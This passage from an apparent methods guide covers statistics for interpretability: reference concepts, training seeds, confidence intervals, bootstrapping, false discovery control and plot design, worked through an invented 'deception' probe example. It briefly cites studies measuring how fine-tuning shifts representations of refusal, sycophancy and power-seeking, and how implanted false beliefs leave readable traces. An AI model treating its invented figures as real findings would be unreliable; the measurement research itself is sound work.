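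This result is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. Even if the researchers had chosen "minute" in advance, ranking first among 18 concepts would give a p-value of 1/18, or 0.056. In fact, they singled it out after looking at several measures in five layers. The span also depends on one extreme example out of 50. In a separate check, leaving out the outermost 5 percent of examples reduced the average span by 17 to 29 percent, so a single unusual sentence could explain much of the change. The average distance to the mean direction would be a more robust measure.

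### Fine-tuning that affects some concepts more than others

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* tracked seven concepts related to safety or values in four language models fine-tuned on mathematics or programming: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. Its score is the distance ratio introduced at the start, here called $r$. Training the models to imitate example solutions brought the two class means closer for some concepts, particularly refusal and power-seeking, while the distances for stereotypes and coordination stayed fairly stable. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the distances.

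Because the study had no unrelated concepts, the stable ones have to serve as references. They are better than nothing, since they make uniform shrinkage unlikely. For ratios, the excess change should use logarithms:

$$\log r_{\text{target}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log r_b$$

If fine-tuning shrinks every distance by 10 percent, each ratio includes a factor of 0.9, which cancels when one ratio is divided by another. In one Qwen2.5-3B run, the ratio for refusal was 0.87, a 13 percent decline. We can't tell how much of that decline is specific to refusal, because nobody measured the change for concepts like kitchen tools.

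The researchers also did not measure all seven concepts in the same way. They chose a separate layer for each concept, where its two classes were easiest to tell apart, so a concept may have shifted more because its layer changed more. Measuring all the concepts at all the chosen layers would remove this problem. The researchers also used pairs of prompts for refusal but pairs of continuations for the other concepts.

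The study's main evidence that the shifts matter is that they correlate with changes in behaviour. Across checkpoints of the trained models, the seven correlations ranged in magnitude from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking, and all were significant after correction for multiple tests. These correlations are high, but the data include successive checkpoints from the same runs, and imitation training changed both the representations and the behaviour more than reinforcement learning did. A general measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point could therefore correlate with many behaviours. The representations kept moving away from the original model even in cases where the behaviour partly recovered.

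The negative correlations for sycophancy and power-seeking add to this doubt. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* suggests that the behavioural measure may run in the opposite direction, which could explain the sign. It also suggests that the concept vector may encode the absence of the behaviour, but that cannot be the reason, because swapping the two classes leaves the distance between their means unchanged. A more convincing test would correlate each concept's shift with all seven behaviours and check whether the correlations are highest where concept and behaviour match.

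### When the change really is specific

Some fine-tuning does leave a mark that points to one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or giving risky financial advice. The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer:

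$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big]$$

Here $j$ is the token position and $n$ is the number of texts. To interpret this difference, the researchers inserted it into a neutral prompt and looked at which words the model predicted. For the baking model, these included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "art". As a baseline, they did the same with each model's average activations. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which made it produce text resembling its training data.

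In a further test, another language model had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With these results, it identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as when it could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

This change is general in the sense that it appears even in texts unrelated to baking, but it affects concepts very differently. Adding $\bar\delta$ to an activation changes its dot product with a fixed concept vector $v_c$ by $v_c \cdot \bar\delta$, which should be large for baking and small for most references. The excess change would therefore detect the addition of $\bar\delta$.

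A refitted probe would miss a shift that is the same for every text, because the constant $b$ can absorb the shift, and in a difference of means it cancels. A fixed vector is therefore the better choice here, provided that fine-tuning has not rotated the concept's direction much.

This kind of fine-tuning may not be typical. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the shift to overfitting, because all the training texts share a subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well. Methods tested only on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore detect specific changes more easily than they would in models with broader training.

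A large excess change also does not show how the model uses the concept. If fine-tuning on deceptive dialogues raises a model's deception score equally on every text, including weather reports, the model has not become better at recognizing deception. To test for that, researchers can compare the score's change on deceptive texts with its change on honest ones. When the score is a dot product with a fixed vector, subtracting one change from the other removes any shift common to all texts and leaves any improvement in telling the two kinds apart.

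## Seeds, error bars and repeated tests

In the invented case, the rises of 0.15 for deception and 0.13 for the reference concepts came from a single training run. A second run with a different seed might have given 0.12 and 0.14, which would reverse the sign of the excess change. Researchers have to repeat the measurement to find out whether the sign holds, and what they can conclude depends on what they change between repetitions.

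### What a repetition changes

| What changes | Claim that the repetitions support |
|---|---|
| The model's initial weights and order of training data | Models trained this way show the effect |
| The fine-tuning run, starting from the same pretrained model | Fine-tuning this model in this way has the effect |
| The training of the probe | The score does not come from one lucky fit |
| The examples that define the concept | Other examples of the same kind would give a similar vector |
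| The test texts | The score holds for other texts of the same kind |
| The wording of the prompts | The effect does not depend on one wording |
| The reference concepts | The target stands out from concepts of this kind, beyond the ones on the list |

One row cannot stand in for another. To see why, write the score of text $i$ in training run $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + A_j + B_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all possible runs and texts, $A_j$ is what is peculiar to the run, $B_i$ is what is peculiar to the text, and $e_{ij}$ is the rest. If a study measures $J$ runs on the same $I$ texts, the variance of its average score is

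$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJ}$$

With a single run, $J$ is 1, and the first term stays at $\sigma_A^2$ however many texts the researcher adds. Suppose the scores of single texts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the averages of different runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 texts from one run, the 95 percent interval extends only 0.012 on either side of the average, but two runs would typically differ by about 0.07. The researcher can't correct for this, because $\sigma_A$ can't be estimated from one run. Training ten probes on one model has the same weakness, because the model was still trained only once.

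Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. On top of each copy, they trained a system to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy varied little between copies, at 62.6 percent with a spread of 1.2 points. They also measured gender bias as the correlation between each system's preferences for 60 occupations and the real gender statistics of those occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so someone who measured only one copy could have reported almost no bias or a strong one.

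Each repetition has to include the whole measurement. Two networks with different initial weights have no common coordinate system, so a concept vector from one run usually means nothing in another. Researchers should fit the vector or probe again in each run and compare the scores.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose that five training runs give rises of 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19 for deception. Their standard deviation $s$ is 0.032, which describes how much single runs differ and doesn't shrink as the study adds runs. The standard error $s/\sqrt n$ is 0.014 and describes the uncertainty of the average. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true average in 95 percent of studies. Its half-width is

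$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for $s$ being an estimate. For five runs it is 2.78, so the half-width is 0.039. The same five numbers can have error bars of 0.014, 0.032 or 0.039, so a plot is hard to interpret if the type of error bar isn't given.

The multiplier is very large for small numbers of runs. In this table, the two half-widths are in units of $s$, and all the figures assume that scores vary normally between runs:

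| Runs | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for one new run | How often ±1 standard error contains the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 58% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 3.04 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.37 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 2.14 | 67% |

Going from three seeds to five halves the interval, which makes the fourth and fifth seeds a very good investment.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, retrained an image classifier five times and plotted probe accuracy by layer for two concepts. The shaded areas, which they call confidence bands, show one standard deviation. A 95 percent interval for the average accuracy would be 1.24 times as wide, and one for the accuracy of a sixth classifier would be about three times as wide.

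The small number of test images is a bigger problem. For one concept, a transition from fine to coarse detail within an image, Konz and colleagues had only 20, so each image changes the accuracy by 5 points. If the true accuracy were 80 percent, the standard error from the choice of images would be about 9 points. Konz and colleagues tested all five classifiers on the same 20 images, so the band over classifiers misses most of this error. They also removed up to 10,000 of the training images that mattered most for the concept and found no change in accuracy, but a test on 20 images could easily have missed a moderate drop.

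### How many runs a study needs

The required number of runs depends on the smallest difference that would matter, here called $d$. Let $s_D$ be the standard deviation of the excess change across runs. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level detects a difference if the average is about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed in 80 percent of studies, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Setting $d$ equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

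$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s_D}{d}\right)^2$$

When the answer is small, the t distribution adds about two more runs.

Measuring the target and the references in the same runs can make $s_D$ much smaller. If $s_T$ and $s_R$ are the standard deviations of the two changes and $\rho$ is their correlation across runs, then

$$s_D^2 = s_T^2 + s_R^2 - 2\rho\, s_T s_R$$

The correlation is probably often high, because a run with a large generic change $g$ raises the scores for both deception and kitchen tools. Suppose both changes have a standard deviation of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.9, and the smallest difference that matters is the 0.02 from the invented case. Then $s_D$ is 0.013, and six runs are enough. If the researcher measured deception in one set of runs and the references in another, $s_D$ would be 0.042, and the researcher would need 37 runs in each set. The researcher also loses much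 of this advantage by measuring both in the same runs but comparing two separate error bars instead of computing one for the difference.

Pairing helped Sellam and colleagues test whether they had reduced gender bias. They trained each of the 25 copies a little further on text with randomly swapped pronouns. Afterwards, the bias correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps considerably with the original range of 0.1 to 0.7. But the correlation fell in most copies, and the average fell from 0.423 to 0.261. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.001.

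However, a precise estimate of the excess change is not yet evidence of specificity. With enough runs, roughly half of any set of unrelated concepts would reliably exceed the average of the others. In the invented case, six of the twenty references rose at least as much as deception, and fifty more runs might confirm this. The interval over seeds shows whether the gap of 0.02 recurs. Researchers still need the rank test, applied to each concept's average over the seeds, to find out whether a gap of that size is unusual. Even if deception came first in all ten runs, the p-value would still be 1/21, because every run compares the same 21 concepts.

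### Resampling seeds and texts together

When both the runs and the texts are samples, the error bar should reflect both. Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at hand. Sellam and colleagues propose a version called the Multi-Bootstrap, which works as follows for $J$ runs and $I$ texts:

1. Draw $J$ runs with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
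2. Draw $I$ texts with replacement in the same way.
3. Average the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn texts.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval.

For a paired comparison, each repetition uses the same drawn runs for both sides. In a study of deception, the researcher would use the same drawn runs for all 21 concepts but draw texts separately for each concept. A researcher who trains several probes per run should first average over the probes within each run.

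A bootstrap should also resample related texts as a group. Sellam and colleagues had 720 test sentences, but they resampled the 60 occupations when they studied bias, because the bias measure has one value per occupation. A study with 50 deception scenarios should likewise resample scenarios. If the bootstrap also refits the probes, the researcher has to split the texts into training and test sets before resampling. Otherwise copies of one text can end up in both sets.

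In a second comparison, Sellam and colleagues asked whether it helps to train on swapped pronouns from the very beginning. They trained another 25 models for this, and the average bias correlation was 0.064 lower than in the models with only a little extra training. The p-value depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

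When only variation between runs is counted, the result looks convincing, but it shows only that new runs would show the difference on these same 60 occupations. The second row shows that even without any uncertainty from the runs, the p-value would have been about 0.05, so the study needed more occupations at least as much as more training runs.

Bootstrapping doesn't make up for having very few runs, and a t interval is safer. With three runs, the chance of drawing the lowest one three times is 1/27, or 3.7 percent, which is more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval cuts off at each end. A bootstrap over runs alone therefore gives the range from the lowest run to the highest. If scores vary symmetrically, this range contains the true average only 75 percent of the time, because all three runs have a one in four chance of falling on the same side of it.

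### How much training runs differ

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful data for probing studies. It extends the Pythia suite to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, and plotted the average score over seeds with a band of one standard deviation. The curves were similar in most runs, with scores beginning to improve around step 1,000 and, for most properties, levelling off around step 10,000.

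Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy on standard tasks. A researcher who picked one run at random would have a 20 percent chance of studying only an outlier, and one who picked three would have a 47 percent chance of missing both outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged a run if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This rule can never flag a run when there are only five, because one value among five can be at most 1.79 standard deviations from an average that includes it.

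Dropping runs with loss spikes narrows the interval, but the claim then covers only runs without them. Dropping them is reasonable if the researcher chooses the criterion before looking at any concept scores.

Runs with similar averages can also differ on individual examples. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often the models gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions across seeds, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. Agreement settled at about 0.5, even though most runs of the same model size were about equally accurate. A claim about how a model represents a single sentence therefore needs more caution than a claim about an average over many sentences.

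Alignment scores can vary much more than the representations behind them. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained small transformers on an artificial language and compared them with brain scans of 102 people who were learning it. Some models learned to predict the next token, and others learned to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. The researchers trained ten copies of each kind from different initial weights and correlated the copies with one another. They did this for the internal geometry, meaning which sentences have similar representations, and for the map of brain regions that matched the model:

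| Model | Layer | Internal geometry | Brain map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Prediction | 2 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Judgement | 1 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Judgement | 2 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

The judgement models resembled one another internally slightly more than the prediction models did, yet their brain maps had little in common. A map from a single judgement model would have seemed to show a match in particular brain regions, but another seed would have given different ones. After averaging over the ten copies, the match was significant in the first layer but not in the second. Yang and colleagues therefore advise caution about where the judgement model's match lies. I suspect the match is weak, so small differences between copies determine where it appears, but their data aren't enough to tell.

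The repetitions in the Pythia study by Wang and colleagues varied only the probes. The control probes for parts of speech varied about eight times as much across seeds as the real ones (roughly 0.04 against 0.005 bits), so nearly all of the seed noise in the corrected score comes from the controls. With the same six probes in total, using one real and five control probes instead of three of each would reduce the corrected score's standard error from 0.023 to 0.019 bits, but a single real probe leaves no way to check that real probes still agree.

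All of these probes use the same pretrained model at each size, so their agreement doesn't show whether the results would hold for a second pretraining run. This can be checked for Pythia-410M, because the nine additional runs in PolyPythias have checkpoints at all 19 training steps that Wang and colleagues used.

### Picking the best layer after looking

Repeated measurements can also mislead when the researcher reports only the most impressive one. Suppose a study tests 24 layers, and an unremarkable concept has a 5 percent chance of passing at each. If the layers were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71 percent. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the real figure is lower, but it is usually well above 5 percent.

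The remedy is to run the same search for every reference concept as for the target. The researcher first standardizes the scores at each layer, using the mean and standard deviation over all the concepts, including the target. Otherwise the layer with the widest spread would supply most of the maxima. Each concept then gets its maximum over layers, and the rank test compares these maxima. The test needs no assumption about how strongly the layers correlate, because the reference concepts' scores correlate across layers in much the same way as the target's. With 24 independent layers and normally distributed scores, an ordinary concept's best layer typically lies 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and one concept in twenty reaches 2.86. The corresponding threshold for a single layer chosen in advance is 1.64. If the study also searched over checkpoints, token positions or prompts, the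 maximum must include those too.

Researchers can also choose the layer on one half of the texts and test it on the other. This guards against choosing a layer that did well only on particular texts, but both halves still use the same model. To rule out a peculiarity of one training run, researchers would have to choose the layer in some runs and test it in others. A plot of "the clearest seed" also exaggerates the effect, because the best of ten equally good runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean.

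Testing several targets also requires a correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 12 target concepts, each would need a p-value of 0.0042 or less, which the rank test can produce only with at least 239 reference concepts.

### Controlling false discoveries among many features

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. This is too strict for a study that screens hundreds of features and can tolerate a few false positives. Such a study can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

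Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Pythia-70M. The aim was to find the latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive. The autoencoder has 32,768 latents, and the study kept the 512 most active ones on 4,096 sentences. For each latent, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with nearly the same correlations to the other latents but no information of its own about the sentiment labels. A classifier then received all 1,024 variables and predicted the sentiment. Each latent's statistic is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

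$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a latent is useless, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones have reached $+t$ by luck. The procedure selects all latents at or above the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

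where $q$ is the tolerated false discovery rate. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. This means that at most 11 latents can have had a value of −0.158 or lower, since a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee limits only the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so this list of 129 could contain more than 13 false ones. It also assumes that the knockoffs correctly imitate the distribution of the latents, but Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, and sparse latents are often exactly zero. The study used one random seed, and a new draw of knockoffs might have selected a somewhat different list.

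Enkhbayar also reports that the selected latents had statistics 5.4 times the typical size among the rejected ones. Part of this gap comes from the sorting itself, since selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2. The procedure tests whether a latent adds anything to the other 511, so it may reject two latents that carry the same information. The result therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent carry no information about sentiment. Running the procedure with shuffled labels should select almost no latents, and running it with an unrelated property of the reviews would show whether 129 selected latents is a large number.

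### When retraining costs too much

One objection is that training a large model ten times to put error bars on a plot takes too much compute. Sellam and colleagues estimate that each of their BERT pretraining runs took 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards.

One option is to repeat the training with smaller models. In PolyPythias, probe scores followed very similar courses across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. But this figure covers all seven properties and all checkpoints together, and scores that rise together correlate highly anyway. It doesn't show that an excess change of 0.02 in a small model would also appear in a large one. The loss spikes are a more direct reason for caution, because they occurred only at the largest of the five sizes and the forty runs of smaller models showed no sign of them.

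Released suites save other researchers from having to train the models themselves. Besides PolyPythias and the 25 copies of BERT, van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten GPT-2 models with 600 checkpoints each. The largest models in the public suites they describe have 410 million parameters. Another group trained ten versions of Llama-2-7B but did not release the checkpoints. The public suites work well for testing a method, for example to see how much an excess change usually varies between runs, but less well for supporting claims about abilities that only larger models have.

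Researchers often have enough compute to repeat just the training stage that a claim is about. The extra training with swapped pronouns took 50,000 steps, compared with two million for the original pretraining. To test whether fine-tuning on deceptive dialogues raises a model's deception score, researchers can fine-tune the same pretrained model ten times. The result applies to fine-tuning that model, and another pretrained model might respond differently.

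Finally, researchers can limit the claim to the one model they have. This is enough for someone auditing a deployed system, because users interact with that system and not with the average of all the models its developers might have trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that bootstrapping still takes little compute here, because it can reuse stored activations. The study must then avoid conclusions about training in general. One run can support the claim that this model's deception score rose more than its scores for twenty other concepts, but not the claim that training on dialogue teaches models about deception.

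## How to draw and read a reference plot

A reference plot shows the target concept and its baselines on the same axes, so readers can see how much of a rise the concept shares with its baselines. It needs an upper panel for the scores and a lower panel for the excess change.

### The upper panel

| Element | How to draw it | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target curve | Thick line for the average over seeds, with a 95% interval | How far the score rose, and how surely |
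| Reference curves | One thin grey line per concept, averaged over the same seeds | How real but unrelated concepts moved |
| Reference band | Pale shading from the lowest reference to the highest | Whether the target is unusual |
| Control-task curve | Dashed line for the same probe with random labels | How much the probe can memorize |
| Null network's curve | Dotted line for the average of many random networks, with their spread | What the architecture and the input supply |

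All five elements share one vertical axis. An untrained network's score is a horizontal line on a plot over training, because the network has no training steps, and a curve on a plot over layers. The control-task score needs its own curve, because plotting only the difference between it and the concept score would hide which of the two changed.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, for example, uses unrelated words for its reference bands, which it shows as shaded regions. With twenty references, an ordinary concept has a 1 in 21 chance of lying above the band at any one checkpoint and a higher chance of doing so at one or more checkpoints, so a target briefly leaving the band is weak evidence. The researcher should choose in advance which checkpoint will decide the result, or compare each concept's maximum across checkpoints, as in the test for picking the best layer.

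The thin lines have to stay visible because the band shows only the highest and lowest references at each point. A band from 0.05 to 0.21 looks the same whether the other eighteen concepts are spread evenly across it or bunched at the bottom. It also doesn't show whether the same concept is at the top throughout.

Plots over training usually need a logarithmic horizontal axis. Ten of the 19 checkpoints that Wang and colleagues used fall within the first 512 of 143,000 steps, which would fill only the first 0.4 percent of a linear axis. However, a logarithmic axis makes steepness harder to interpret. If a score rises by 0.05 between steps 64 and 128 and by 0.10 between steps 64,000 and 128,000, the later rise looks twice as steep, but the earlier one was 500 times as fast per training step.

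### The lower panel

The lower panel shows the target's excess change, with an interval that comes from the differences within each run. Behind it, the researcher can draw the same quantity for every reference concept $b$, comparing it with the other references:

$$E_b(t) = \Delta S_b(t) - \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{k \ne b} \Delta S_k(t)$$

$\Delta S_b(t)$ is the change in the reference's score since the first checkpoint, and $B$ is the number of references. These lines show how large the excess is for ordinary concepts.

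Economists draw nearly the same plot when they study a policy that affected only one region. *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, a tutorial, uses a policy that California introduced in 1989 as its example. The method builds a weighted average of other states that resembles California before the policy, then plots the gap between California and that average. It repeats this for each of the other states as if that state had introduced the policy. These placebo gaps correspond to the reference concepts. Before 1989 all the lines overlap near zero, and afterwards California's falls below almost every other.

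To get a p-value, the tutorial divides each state's average squared gap after 1989 by its average before 1989. California has the highest ratio of all 39 states, so $p = 1/39$, or 0.026. Keeping only the placebo states that the method fitted well before 1989 leaves 19 of them, and the p-value becomes 1/20, or 0.050. California still ranks first, and the p-value rises because there are fewer states to compare it with. Readers therefore need to know the rule for keeping references as well as the p-value.

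The tutorial also tests a false start date, treating the policy as if it had begun in 1985. A modest gap opens between 1985 and 1988, and it widens much more after the real start. A fine-tuning study could run the same test on checkpoints from before the fine-tuning. If deception's excess had already grown by 0.02 over an equally long stretch of earlier training, there would be little reason to attribute a further 0.02 increase to the fine-tuning.

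### The invented case, worked through

Suppose that researchers repeat the invented deception study with five seeds. These are the rises from the first checkpoint to the last, all of them invented:

| Seed | Deception | Average of twenty references | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
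| Average | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The five excesses have a standard deviation of 0.010 and a standard error of $0.010/\sqrt5$, or 0.0045. With the multiplier of 2.78 for five runs, the 95 percent interval extends 0.012 on either side of the average:

$$0.020 \pm 0.012 = [0.008,\ 0.032]$$

The interval excludes zero, so the excess is repeatable. The researchers could not have concluded this after only three seeds. The average excess would have been 0.017, with a standard error of 0.0067 and a multiplier of 4.30, so the interval would have run from −0.012 to 0.045 and included zero.

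In the upper panel, the same data seem to show no difference. The 95 percent interval is 0.121 to 0.179 for deception's rise and 0.101 to 0.159 for the references' average, so the two mostly overlap. Both intervals are wide because some runs raise every score more than others do. Franz and Loftus (2012), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, describe this problem in psychology, where each person takes part in several conditions. In their example, everyone performs better when they see a stimulus for longer, but people differ so much that ordinary error bars hide the pattern. They recommend plotting the differences between conditions with their own error bars, as the lower panel does for the target and the average reference.

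Franz and Loftus also warn against a popular shortcut, which is to shift each person's scores so that everyone has the same average and then compute ordinary error bars. With $J$ conditions, these bars are too short by a factor of $\sqrt{(J-1)/J}$. This factor is 0.71 for two conditions, such as deception and the references' average. Here, the shortcut would give each of the two points a standard error of 0.0022 instead of the correct 0.0032. It can also spread the variability of one noisy condition over all the others, so that a reader can't see which comparison is unreliable.

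The interval does not settle whether deception is unusual. For that, the researchers need the twenty individual references. Suppose that their rises, averaged over the five seeds, are as follows:

- above deception: 0.21, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.16
- below deception: 0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13, 0.12, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05

Six references rose more than deception, so the rank test gives $p = 7/21$, or 0.33. In the lower panel, the references' excesses run from −0.08 to 0.08, and deception's 0.02 lies well inside that range. Two of the six references exceed deception by only 0.01, so more runs might put both below it, but even then the p-value would be 5/21, or 0.24. Deception reliably rises a little more than the average reference, but so do several other concepts on the list.

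Now suppose that deception had risen by another 0.10 in every run, for an average of 0.25. The excess would be 0.12, with an interval from 0.108 to 0.132, which is as wide as before and also excludes zero. But deception would now have risen more than any of the twenty references, the highest of which rose by 0.21, so the p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048.

A rise of 0.40 would give the same p-value, because this is the smallest p-value possible with twenty references. It is therefore worth also reporting the excess relative to the spread of the references. The references' rises have a standard deviation of 0.041, so an excess of 0.02 is about half a standard deviation and an excess of 0.12 is almost three.

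### What the caption must state

The same shading can mean different things, even within one paper. In one of Wang and colleagues' plots, the band covers the middle half of the layers of Pythia-1B, so it shows how layers differ and doesn't measure variation across seeds. In another, the band spans nine pairs of seeds. These pairs combine three real probes with three control probes, so there are fewer than nine independent repetitions, and all use one pretrained model. Without the captions, which explain both bands, a reader could easily mistake either one for a confidence interval over training runs.

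NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, tells authors to explain in the caption what a figure shows and what its main message is. It also advises them to keep captions and text legible in black and white. The lines of a reference plot can be told apart in black and white if they differ in thickness and dashes as well as colour.

For the invented case, a sufficient caption might read:

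> **Deception rises about as much as unrelated concepts do (invented data).** The thick line shows deception, averaged over five training runs that differ in initial weights and data order, with a 95% t interval. The grey lines show twenty reference concepts, averaged over the same runs, and the shading shows their full range at each checkpoint. The dashed line shows the same probe with random labels, and the dotted line shows the average of 100 untrained networks. The lower panel shows deception's change minus the references' average change, with a 95% interval from the five differences. We chose the layer and the references before measuring deception. At the last checkpoint, six of the twenty references had risen more than deception (p = 7/21).

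The fraction at the end shows how many references there were and that the count includes the target. Phipson and Smyth found that most published permutation tests leave out this correction.

If the researchers chose the layer after looking at the results, the caption should include how many layers they searched and whether they searched the same ones for every reference. Comparing models of different depths raises a similar problem, since a deeper model has more layers and so more chances to find a high peak. Searching the same number of evenly spaced depths in each model avoids this problem.

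### Patterns and the claims they permit

| Pattern | Claim it permits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Target and references rise together | Many concepts became easier to measure | Whether the model also learned something specific to each |
| Only the target rises | The change is specific, compared with these references | Surface cues, untested relatives, and whether the model uses the concept |
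| Target and close relatives rise, other references don't | The representation of this family of concepts changed | Whether any change belongs to the target alone |
| Target rises in some seeds only | This kind of training can produce the rise | How often it does, and why in those runs |
| Target stays flat while references fall | The target held up better than the references | Whether the model learned anything about it |
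| Target and control-task curves rise together | Words or other recurring inputs became easier to recognize | Whether the concept did too |

Readers can mistake a flat target for a rising one if they look only at the lower panel. If deception doesn't change while the references fall by 0.13, deception's excess change is 0.13, so the curve looks like learning.

A heat map of probe accuracy can also show only the target responding, but it supports a different claim. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) presents one with a row per probe and a column per concept. Linear probes on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B were almost perfectly accurate on their own concepts and at chance on all the others, so each probe detects its own concept rather than a property the concepts share. But a reference plot of each concept's score on its own probe would show all the concepts close together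 at the top. The specificity of a probe therefore doesn't establish that a change is specific to that probe's concept.

When closely related concepts rise with the target, the researcher should check whether the measurement can tell them apart. Scherbakov and colleagues split the stories for each of their 1,036 concepts into two halves, built a vector from each half, and used the difference between the two vectors to estimate the noise. In all three models, the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times this estimate. If that ratio were close to 1, the curves for deception and, say, secrecy could be two noisy versions of the same measurement. A high ratio shows only that the directions are distinct; their curves can still rise together.

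When there are only a few runs, drawing each one as its own line is better than drawing only their average, because a rise may appear in only some seeds. For example, if the excess is 0.10 in two runs and zero in the other three, the average is 0.04, which is not close to the result of any run. The interval around that average runs from −0.03 to 0.11. Although it includes zero, concluding that there is no effect would be wrong if new test texts and new probes confirm the rise in the same two runs. The results also don't show that training usually has the effect, because two runs out of five are compatible with a true share from about 5 to 85 percent.

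Averages over layers can hide the same kind of split. Wang and colleagues measured when word frequency became easier to read in Pythia-1B. Of the 14 usable layers, five had their steepest rise between steps 32 and 64, and eight between steps 512 and 1,000. The average time falls between these two groups. They plotted the distribution of the layers' times next to the average, which makes the split visible.

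### Plots that mislead

If the target were drawn alone, the invented rise from 0.20 to 0.35 would look convincing. Adding the references doesn't help much if they have their own axis. If deception's axis runs from 0.20 to 0.35 and the references' axis runs from 0 to 1, deception's rise of 0.15 fills the whole height of its panel, while the references' average rise of 0.13 fills only 13 percent of theirs.

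Rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 has the opposite effect, because a reference that rose by 0.05 then climbs as high as a target that rose by 0.15. Wang and colleagues use this scaling in a plot that compares *when* different measures change, where it works well because the measures have different units. Their overview of the 12 concepts also uses different axes in different panels, as they note in the caption. This makes the shape of each curve easier to see, but readers can't compare heights across panels by eye.

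A line at zero is a poor substitute for references when ordinary concepts don't score zero. In Scherbakov and colleagues' study, the vector for warmth against coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 concepts. A cosine of 0.15 with one of them would look like a connection next to a zero line, even though more than half of them score higher.

To show whether deception is unusual, the plot's band should cover the range of the references. In the invented case, that range is 0.05 to 0.21, which includes deception's 0.15. A band based on the standard error of the references' average rise can mislead, even if the plot includes all the right data. With twenty references, that standard error is $0.041/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.009. A band of one standard error runs from 0.121 to 0.139, so deception is clearly above it, but eighteen of the twenty references are outside it as well. Even a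 95 percent interval for the average, from 0.111 to 0.149, leaves deception just outside.

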